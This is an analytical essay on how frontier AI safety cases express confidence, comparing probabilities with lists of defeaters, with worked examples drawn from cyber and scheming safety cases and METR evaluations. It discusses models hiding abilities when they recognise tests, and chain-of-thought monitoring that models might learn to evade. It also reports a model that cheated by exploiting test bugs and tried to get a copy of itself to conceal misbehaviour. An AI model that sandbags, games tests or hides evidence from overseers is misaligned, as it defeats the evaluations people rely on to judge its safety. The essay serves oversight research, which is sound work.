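Outsiders can rerun the procedure, and Barrett and colleagues value it for being reproducible and open to inspection. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so agreement among them, or between repeated runs, is weak evidence that the answer is right. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to remain necessary for now, perhaps with help from models.

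### Searching for doubts before ranking them

Barrett and colleagues also wrote a checklist to help developers find defeaters in an inability argument. It has four parts:

- Faulty reasoning. For example, "uplift" may have a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than in the claims below, or a test meant to show that the model lacks an ability may have assumed so from the start.
- Uncertainty about the future, such as attackers who have undisclosed AI tools of their own.
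- Missing interactions, such as a weakness in another company's software that makes the model more dangerous, or two safety cases that rely on incompatible assumptions.
- Bias. For example, a team may have picked an unusually hard task to represent an ability, so that the model would be likely to fail it.

They recommend that the team search first, then colleagues who did not work on the case, then outsiders. They compare the outsiders to a prosecutor facing a defence lawyer, because the two sides' opposite biases may partly cancel out. For example, they cite an outside review of an American missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A participant said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

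Developers rarely have time to investigate every defeater at once, so Barrett and colleagues propose an order. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the system or the case if they proved real. For the rest, the team calculates a score:

score = (chance that the defeater is real + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort to investigate

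The team can weight the three quantities differently. For the seven-day limit, Barrett and colleagues assumed the following figures and gave all three equal weight:

| Defeater | Chance that it is real | Gain if refuted | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks stay hidden for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Pressure stops managers from shutting down | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

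They assumed that refuting the first defeater would raise confidence in the detection evidence from 60% to 85%, which would raise confidence in the seven-day limit from 17% to 25%. Refuting only the second would raise confidence in the limit from 17% to 20%. Refuting both would raise it to only about 28%.

The score ranks late detection first, which is sensible, but the calculated confidence has almost no influence on it. Without the gains, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, in the same order. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are about a tenth the size of the other inputs and advise teams to test how much the weights matter.

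The formula also adds two things that cannot both happen, because a team cannot gain confidence by refuting a defeater that turns out to be real. It makes more sense as a rough way to find serious problems early and with little effort. To measure the expected rise in confidence, a team would multiply the gain from refuting the defeater by the chance that it is false.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence, as Goodenough and colleagues hold, or only restore it to its earlier level, but their formula depends on refutation raising confidence.

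### A doubt that stops the calculation

Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, Barrett and colleagues should not have done the calculation while defeaters were unsettled, because any probability attached to the claims above them is meaningless. They think the defeater about late detection is probably real, and cite Stuxnet, a computer worm, and Pegasus, a spyware program, as examples of attacks on weaknesses that went undetected for long periods. To continue, they assumed for the sake of the exercise that the remaining doubt was minor.

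Bloomfield and Rushby sort remaining concerns by the risk they pose. A significant concern exceeds the acceptable risk threshold on its own, so engineers must remove or reduce it. Minor concerns are each below the threshold but might exceed it together, so their number and combined severity must stay low enough. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code checker might be acceptable when 100 would not. Negligible concerns do not matter even in large numbers.

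An expert placing late detection in this scheme would have to estimate how likely a novel attack is to stay hidden and how much harm it would do. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can describe such attacks in advance. For the same reason, nobody can say much about the attacks that monitoring would miss. Barrett and colleagues expect this difficulty to recur with other kinds of harm from frontier AI. One direction they suggest is to argue that the people and systems targeted could withstand an attack, which relies less on predicting what the attack will be.

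### The same three steps as a confidence map

An eliminative version of the argument would list the doubts about each step. The short map below is an invented example that includes the two defeaters Barrett and colleagues name, five others, and made-up results.

| Step | Doubt | Status | What settled it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Novel attacks stay hidden for weeks | Unresolved | Reduce the model's ability to create novel attacks, then test it again |
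| Detection | Both sources of reports miss the same attacks | Unresolved | Compare their records of past attacks |
| Revision | The team knew about the drill in advance | Removed | An unannounced drill took four days |
| Revision | The drill's recorded times are wrong | Removed | System logs agree with them |
| Removal | The shutdown test used an older version of the service | Removed | Engineers repeated it on the current version |
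| Removal | Pressure stops managers from shutting down | Unresolved | Give an independent body authority over the shutdown |
| All three | Work stops between steps, for example over a weekend | Unresolved | Run all three steps as one drill that starts on a Friday |

The engineers have removed three of seven doubts, so the score is 3|7.

A decision-maker who receives only the 21.8% learns that the developer would probably miss at least one deadline. She can also find out how much improving each step would help, which the map does not show. Perfect detection would raise the figure to 45%, perfect removal to 39% and perfect revision to 27%. No single improvement would make success more likely than not, so she should not accept a plan to fix one step and release the model.

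She can see from the map what kind of problem each doubt is. One doubt is that managers might refuse to use the shutdown software, and more tests of the software would not resolve it. Resolving it requires changing who makes the decision, which is why Barrett and colleagues propose the independent authority. She cannot tell from the 56% for removal whether the weakness lies in the software or in the people. She can also see from the map that revision has no open doubts, whereas someone with only the figures would see 81% and might ask for further work there.

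The score of 3|7 adds little and could mislead her. If the engineers settled the doubts about weekends and about overlapping reports, the score would rise to 5|7, but a hidden attack could still make the seven-day limit impossible to meet.

The figures show partial progress better than the map does. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* notes that a defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. If better monitoring halved the number of attacks that stay hidden, the first doubt would remain unresolved and the map would look the same, unless the engineers used grades like those of Diemert and colleagues.

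Both measures of confidence need to be reported with the reasons behind them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why someone raised or dismissed each defeater, which assumptions that judgement relied on, and how badly the defeater could damage the argument. A reviewer can then reopen the question if an assumption changes. The paper also warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

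For executives, Barrett and colleagues recommend a one-page visual summary that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. In their sample, the calculated confidence is low, and they think it could well be low for a real cyber case today. They would also state a risk as a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of none, because the second wording leads people to take more risks.

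Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they would use the numbers only to compare arguments and try out changes. But they found that trying to produce the numbers can improve a safety case, and they suggest that a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be the most realistic aim.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The case covers the company's internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro and is also an inability argument. The company claims that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its setting, and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

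The company gave no probability or verbal grade for its confidence. It named several defeaters and called them important, but said the case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk that these open doubts leave or explain why that risk is acceptable.

Six outsiders reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes their findings. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on the reviewers' draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

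Barrett had led the 2025 attempt to calculate confidence, and Bloomfield is a leading advocate of probabilities. Yet the reviewers did not calculate an overall figure, because the argument still had open defeaters and so had not passed the earlier checks. They compared how likely the test results would be if each claim were true and if it were false, but published only verbal grades. They gave as reasons that the numbers would be highly subjective, that the tests overlapped, and that the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing.

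The grades depend on which claim the evidence has to support. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the company's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use. Their grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern. A single grade or probability for all the evidence would have hidden this difference.

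The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident involved stealth. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm.

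They then wrote three counter-cases, which are the closest thing in this field to an opposing party's case in court. In the first, they argue that the tests cannot show that the model lacks the abilities in question. In the second, they argue that human oversight is weaker than the company assumes, because an AI system can produce more work than people can check and may produce it faster than they can respond. In the third, they argue that testing the product is not enough without evidence about the company's processes and organisation, which other safety-critical industries require.

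The review is open to challenge. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they judged the case by a framework that Bloomfield helped to create. Some of their complaints concern that framework's format, such as the use of arguments of the form "either this or that", which the framework discourages. They were also unsure whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, which would not need the same rigour. They credit the company with being unusually explicit about its argument and its doubts, which made the review possible.

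### Other published cases and risk reports

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used. It lists eight defeaters, with hints for dealing with many of them, so it too expresses confidence as a list of open doubts. The institute has also published a general account of safety cases and, in 2025, a sketch of a case for AI control, which argues that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists these alongside work from Anthropic and other organisations, and reports that none of the alignment safety case work it cites has been formally peer reviewed. It suggests this is because of the field's short timescales.

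Anthropic publishes risk reports and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites risk reports from February and August 2026, the second in redacted form. If such a document rated a risk only as "low", a reader would still need to know what "low" meant and how sure the developer was of the rating.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has served as an outside challenger for some of Anthropic's reports. It reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case describe METR's reviews as the work closest to their own.

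Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers may come to use safety cases before training a model as well as before releasing it. As safety cases multiply, the people who sign them may understand them less. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write their documents. A well-organised safety case may then no longer show that anybody understands the system.

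They propose that the decision-maker write a short safety case whose top claim is that she understands enough to make the decision. She would have to show that she can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. She would also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters. They worked through the idea for a hypothetical robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They were able to design suitable tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

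To argue that its robots are safe, the robot maker needs the AI developer's safety case for the agent, including the open doubts, so that it can check whether those doubts matter in a factory where people work beside the machines. Frontier AI developers do not currently give their customers such cases.

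## Sparse evidence and evidence the tested system can influence

Engineers of reactors and pumps can usually draw on examples of past failures and assume that a part works the same way in a test as in use. Frontier AI developers have hardly any examples of the severe harms they most want to prevent, and a model may recognise a test and act differently. Both problems affect any safety case for frontier AI, but the mistakes they lead to depend on how the case expresses confidence.

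### Hardly any examples of the harm

An engineer needs 4,603 failure-free demands to be 99% confident, in the statistical sense, that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. A developer who wants the same confidence that fewer than one in 100 million uses of a model contribute to a catastrophe would need about 460 million tests without a failure, and a reliable way to recognise a failure. That target is not especially strict, because at a million uses a day, a model exactly at the limit would contribute to a catastrophe every 100 days on average.

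Developers can run tests automatically, so they might be able to run enough of them. It is harder to make the tests resemble the uses that matter, such as a skilled group's attempt at a new kind of attack, and nobody knows how to draw a random sample of such uses.

Aircraft makers also lack data on extremely rare failures, and they make up for it with confidence gained during development. Bloomfield and Rushby, writing mainly about conventional systems such as flight control, say this takes "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, its hazards and how engineers have dealt with them. Nobody yet understands a frontier model that well, since developers train it instead of designing its inner workings.

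The aircraft calculation depends heavily on this understanding. If engineers start out 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, the worst-case calculation gives about a 96% chance that it will run without failure for ten times as many hours as they tested. If they can justify only 50% confidence at the start, the chance falls to about 60%. The calculation also assumes that experience keeps accumulating on one design. A developer that replaces its model every few months must start a new record each time, or argue that the old record still applies.

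Eliminative argumentation works better at first, because engineers can list reasons for doubt without knowing how often anything happens. But they still need evidence to remove the doubts, and for rare harms they may have none. They are then left with a long list of open doubts and little to indicate which is most likely to lead to a disaster.

### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that one doubt could change the result more than twentyfold. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need for the task.

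GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR's estimate depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
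| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success may overstate its ability, because finding a bug in a test is different from doing the task. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

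The interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates. It covers only the uncertainty that remains after someone chooses to count cheating as failure, so a decision-maker who saw only that interval could not tell that the choice mattered. Averaging the three estimates would not help either. With equal weights, the average is at least 117 hours, a figure that none of the scoring methods produces.

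In a confidence map, the possibility that the scores reflect cheating would be an open defeater for the claim about the time horizon until somebody resolved it. METR took a similar position by declaring that none of its estimates was robust.

It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but the scores are the developer's own figures, and a trend drawn from earlier models is weak evidence about anything new in this one.

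METR also observed the model reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR thinks this suggests OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

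Littlewood and Wright's assessor similarly became less confident after seeing 17,921 tests without a failure. A probabilistic model can represent this because it can include both explanations for a clean record. If engineers instead counted removed defeaters, and had listed "the model misbehaves in tests" as one, a clean record would remove it and wrongly raise the score.

The reassuring part of METR's argument is open to question because monitoring that catches obvious cheating could still miss skilled concealment. METR accepts that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot show whether future models are merely getting better at evading monitoring. Finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

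### When a capable model would hide its ability

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and underperforming could make it look less capable. The second error is more dangerous for an inability argument, because the tests show only that the model scored below some limit, while the safety case must establish that it lacks the ability.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this kind of gap with a problem from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force examined damaged aircraft that had returned from combat and found more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes, because the data came only from aircraft that had survived. The holes marked places where an aircraft could be hit and still fly home. A developer that sees only the abilities a model displays has similarly incomplete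 data.

An invented example shows how much a model can weaken a test by hiding its abilities. Suppose a model passes if it scores below a danger limit, and that 95% of models without the dangerous ability pass, while 5% of models with it pass by chance. A model without the ability is therefore 19 times as likely to pass as a model with it.

Now suppose that 30% of capable models would recognise the test and hide the ability, and so would always pass. The share of capable models that pass becomes

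0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335

and the ratio falls from 19 to 0.95 / 0.335, or about 2.8. An assessor who began with even odds would be 95% confident after a pass in the original example, but only 74% confident in this one.

Repeating the test hardly helps. Two independent passes would give a ratio of 19 × 19 = 361 without hiding, but they give only about 3.0 with it. A third pass lowers the ratio to about 2.9, because even an incapable model sometimes fails by chance. However many times the developer repeats the test, at least 30% of capable models will pass every time, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

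| Share of capable models that would hide the ability | Ratio after one pass | Confidence, starting from even odds | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 95% | No limit |
| 1% | 16 | 94% | 100 |
| 5% | 9.7 | 91% | 20 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 87% | 10 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 74% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 2 |

Bloomfield and Rushby have a formula that explains why a second pass adds so little. If C is the claim, and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence, then

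P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁)

A second piece of evidence raises confidence in a claim most when it is likely if the claim is true but unlikely given only the first piece. If there is a 30% chance that a model with the ability hides it, an assessor who has seen one pass should expect another with a probability of about 94%. If the model lacks the ability, the probability is 95%. The second pass therefore multiplies her confidence that the model lacks the ability by only 0.95 / 0.937, which raises it from 74% to 75%.

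Cohen's rule that repeating a test cannot raise a grade leads to the same advice without the 30%. Repetition does not vary the relevant circumstance, which is whether the model can recognise a test, so the developer needs a different kind of evidence.

For example, the developer could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Suppose this would expose 80% of the models that hide the ability and never raise a false alarm. The share of capable models that pass the test and also show no sign of hiding is then

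0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095

so the ratio rises from 2.8 to 10. Reading the reasoning once does far more than any number of repeated tests. But the 80% could fall if the developer had trained the model to keep suspicious reasoning out of its chain of thought, because a model might learn to conceal its intentions. METR lists OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought among the practices it found encouraging.

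No data source provides the 30% figure. A developer can count the models it has caught hiding an ability, but by definition it doesn't know about the ones that succeeded. The calculation is still useful because it shows that, to move from even odds to 99.9% confidence with this kind of test, the assessor would need reason to think that fewer than about one in 1,000 capable models would hide the ability.

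### One flaw beneath two argument legs

A developer might instead add a second argument leg. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, two legs with 95% and 90% confidence together leave 0.5% doubt if they are independent. For an AI model, one leg might be a set of automated tests and the other a trial in which experts try to carry out a harmful task with the model's help. If the model recognises both as tests and holds back, both legs fail for the same reason.

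Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a shared flaw, and that with the flaw present the evidence leaves the claim at even odds. The total doubt in this invented example is

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0545

or about 5.5%, eleven times the original figure. The shared flaw accounts for 5 percentage points of it. Making both legs perfect would reduce the doubt only to 5%, while halving the chance of the flaw would reduce it to about 3%. The developer should therefore spend its effort on the flaw. The second leg still helps, because the first leg alone, with the same flaw, would leave 9.5% doubt.

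In a confidence map of the same argument, engineers might have removed eight other defeaters and left the shared flaw. If they list the flaw once, the score is 8|9. If they list it separately under each leg, perhaps in different words, the score is 8|10. Neither score shows that one problem undermines both legs. A reader of 8|10 might think there are two smaller problems and that fixing either would leave one leg sound.

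This mistake could be avoided without using the count. Engineers could connect one defeater to both legs of the map. In Assurance 2.0, they could attach it to the sideclaim that the legs are independent, which would leave the top claim unsupported. An assessor reading the list of open doubts could also notice that two entries described the same flaw.

The calculation is easier to read but depends on somebody having thought of the shared flaw. An assessor who missed it would report 0.5% doubt and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

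### Doubts nobody has thought of

Under the probabilistic method, an assessor can allow for unknown problems. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that even an argument judged indefeasible deserves less than full confidence, partly because it may rest on a hazard analysis that nobody can declare perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow a safety case to include a nonspecific concern, a worry its authors cannot tie to a particular step. The assessor can assign a probability that this concern will not affect the claim and carry that probability up the argument like any other.

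She has little to base that probability on. She could have two teams search for defeaters separately and compare their lists, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the first team finds 20 defeaters and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so it probably found about half of all defeaters, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing.

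The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. If the teams share a background, they will tend to find the same defeaters. With 14 defeaters on both lists, the estimated total is about 21, which is how many the teams have found, so the search would look complete because both teams had the same blind spots. The estimate also changes if the teams divide their doubts differently.

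In eliminative argumentation, the score i|n doesn't count defeaters that nobody has thought of. Engineers can add "our search may have missed something" to the list, but they can never eliminate it. Marking it as eliminated would be false, and no safety case could be finished while it stayed open, so they have to accept it as a risk. The score doesn't show how large that risk is.

The method's strength is finding unknown doubts before they cause harm. Besides their checklist, Barrett and colleagues recommend automated searches with language models and pre-mortems, in which a team imagines that its safety case has failed and asks for the most likely reason. Under the checklist item "unknown unknowns", they advise teams to acknowledge that some risks are unpredictable and to plan for monitoring that can adapt. This is sensible, but ticking the item does not reveal any risks the team had missed.

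They also propose a new category, contextual doubt, for outside conditions that a developer can't control. For example, another company might launch a tool that makes an existing model more dangerous. They suggest handling such doubts by continuing to check the safety case after release.

New information seems more likely to change a safety case for frontier AI than one for a conventional protection system. A case written before METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might have treated cheating as a minor measurement problem. Each new model may behave in unexpected ways, so it is hard to see how a developer could honestly call a case indefeasible.

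### How a developer could bend each method

Developers can bias a safety case without being dishonest. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, and distinguish people who want an accurate answer from people who want a particular one. A team writing a case for its own model is likely to want a particular answer, since the company wants to release the model.

With probabilities, the easiest assumption to adjust is independence. A developer that calls its two legs independent can report 0.5% doubt, while an assessor who allows for the shared flaw gets 5.5%. The developer can also adjust its priors. If it assumes that only 1% of capable models would hide an ability, one passed test favours inability by 16 to 1. If it assumes 30%, the same test favours inability by less than 3 to 1, and the test results cannot show which assumption is right.

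A developer could also inflate confidence in less obvious ways. Bloomfield and colleagues' software lets users replace a calculated confidence with their own judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several formulas for measuring how strongly evidence supports a claim, and these can rank the same evidence differently. They expect the formulas to agree when support is strong, but a developer with weak evidence could choose the formula that makes it look strongest.

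A developer could misuse even Barrett and colleagues' panel of language models by lowering the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, and presenting the resulting agreement as consensus. Barrett and colleagues chose a high temperature to get diverse opinions. They found that a range of high values gave similar results, while at zero the answers were too alike.

A developer using defeaters can choose which doubts to list and how to divide them. Splitting each of the eight removed doubts in the 8|9 map into three would change the score to 24|25 without any new evidence. The developer could also describe the shared flaw as "tests may not be perfectly realistic", make the tests slightly more realistic, and declare the doubt resolved. Or it could accept the flaw as a residual risk with a confident justification.

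Publishing the inputs to a probability makes bias fairly easy to challenge, because readers can redo the calculation with different inputs. Anyone who reads the list of doubts can also see when one has been split. Leaving out a serious doubt is the hardest manipulation to detect, because the finished document contains no trace of it. This works equally well against either method. The main protection is to have people the developer does not control search for doubts, and it would help if they wrote their own list before seeing the developer's.

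### Combining the two methods

#### Defeaters first, probability afterwards

Assurance 2.0 already combines the two methods by settling defeaters before calculating confidence. But for frontier AI, reviewers may never reach the calculation, as happened in the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case. Companies still make release decisions while defeaters remain open.

Bloomfield and colleagues allow rough calculations on unfinished cases for estimating progress or directing attention. That seems the right way to use such calculations for AI, provided the result is reported with the doubts that remain open.

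The order creates another risk. Once engineers have accepted a doubt as a residual risk, Bloomfield and Rushby let them either ignore it in the calculation or give it a number. Suppose engineers wrongly judge the shared flaw negligible. The calculated doubt is 0.5% if they ignore the flaw and 5.5% if they include it at 10%. A developer should have to include every accepted doubt in the calculation, even with a rough figure, so that readers can see how much it affects the result.

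#### A veto for serious doubts

Under a strict veto, no system goes into use while a serious defeater is unresolved. This suits a doubt like the shared flaw, which better results from either leg cannot offset. It also stops a developer from using many good findings to outweigh a bad one.

But no test will completely remove the doubt that a model may be hiding an ability. If every doubt like this triggered the veto, no model would ever pass. Someone therefore has to decide which doubts are serious, and it should not be the developer.

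A probability can help the assessor decide whether to treat hiding as a serious defeater. Suppose wrongly approving the model is 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, so that she needs 95% confidence, and she starts from even odds that the model has the ability. If more than about 5% of capable models would hide it, no number of passed tests can bring her to 95%. She can then treat hiding as a serious defeater unless the developer gives her good grounds to think the share is lower. She doesn't need a precise estimate, because she only has to judge whether the share is likely to be above or below 5%.

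#### Ranges instead of single figures

An assessor who is unsure of an input can try several values. With the two legs, she might think the chance of a shared flaw is anywhere from 1% to 30%. The total doubt then ranges from about 1% to about 15%. If she could approve the model at 1% but not at 15%, her decision depends on how likely the flaw is, and she needs to learn more about it.

METR has used a range in this way for a less troublesome model. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement for the dangers it was considering, and noted that it had found no critical changes in how OpenAI built or trained the model. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimates differ more than twentyfold even without statistical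 uncertainty, and a range that wide mainly shows that the measurement has failed.

A range can also mislead if it leaves out the largest doubt, as the interval of 5 to 40 hours does.

#### Outside challengers

Outside reviewers are the best protection against overlooking defeaters, but only if they have enough access and can report what they find. Barrett and colleagues cite a survey in which some experts warned that safety cases could become a "box-checking exercise" without thorough external evaluation.

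METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw chain of thought. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report. METR understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

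A safety case that cites an outside review should state what the reviewers could see and who could stop them from publishing. In a confidence map, "the developer could have suppressed an unfavourable finding" is a defeater to the review. An assessor using probabilities should give less weight to a favourable review if she might never have seen an unfavourable one. A regulator could remove the problem by giving reviewers a protected right to report serious concerns to it directly, even when they cannot publish them.

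### The best case for each method alone

Someone who wanted only probabilities could point out that an approver has to weigh a possible disaster against a system's benefits, and she can't work out how from a list of doubts. The calculations also show that repeated tests stop helping at a ratio of about 3.3 and that a shared flaw can account for almost all the remaining doubt, both of which are hard to see in a list. These conclusions hold over a wide range of inputs, so an assessor can use them even if she distrusts every particular figure. Anyone who approves a model has also implicitly judged the danger unlikely enough, even if she refuses to state a probability.

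The case for using only defeaters is that, for the most dangerous AI claims, nobody has numbers worth combining. Writing that 30% of capable models would hide an ability adds nothing to what engineers know, and it may lead readers to think somebody measured it. The statement "A capable model could pass this test by holding back" is true and specific, and it helps engineers decide what to work on next. People without training in statistics can challenge it or add to it, and a list of such statements stays useful when there is too little evidence for any estimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the explanation of how cheating affected the scores was more informative than any of the three estimates.

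The argument for defeaters is stronger when a model is new and there is little relevant data, while the argument for probabilities gets stronger as data accumulate and whenever an approver has to choose between options with different risks.

### AI claims with enough data for a number

Some claims about AI systems can already be quantified. Bloomfield and Rushby advise that when a safety case needs a probability, it should state the probability in the relevant claim and give evidence for it there. They also recognise comparative claims, such as that a new system is at least as reliable as an old one, which need less data than claims about an absolute failure rate. The table applies this advice to some typical claims about frontier AI.

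| Claim | Available evidence | Is a number justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored below a baseline on a fixed set of tasks | The test record | Yes, but only for the scores |
| The model refuses known kinds of harmful request at least 99.9% of the time | Thousands of automatic tests | Yes, for requests like those in the tests |
| The developer can take the model offline within a day | Unannounced drills | Yes, after enough drills |
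| The new model is no more capable than the last one | Both models' scores on the same tasks | Usually a range, if cheating did not distort the scores |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Tests that it may have recognised | Only with an explicit allowance for hiding |
| The model will not contribute to a new kind of catastrophic attack | Almost none | No |

Even the evidence in the favourable rows has limits. The refusal rate is a reliable guide to future behaviour only if future requests resemble the tested ones, but attackers look for requests that the developer did not test. One successful method can spread quickly, so a rate measured last month may no longer hold.

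Drills are better suited to numerical estimates because the developer can repeat them under realistic conditions, but it needs more of them than it might expect. Ten successful drills in a row give 95% statistical confidence only that the shutdown works at least 74% of the time. To show a success rate of at least 99% at the same confidence, the developer would need 299 successful drills in a row, nearly one every day for a year.
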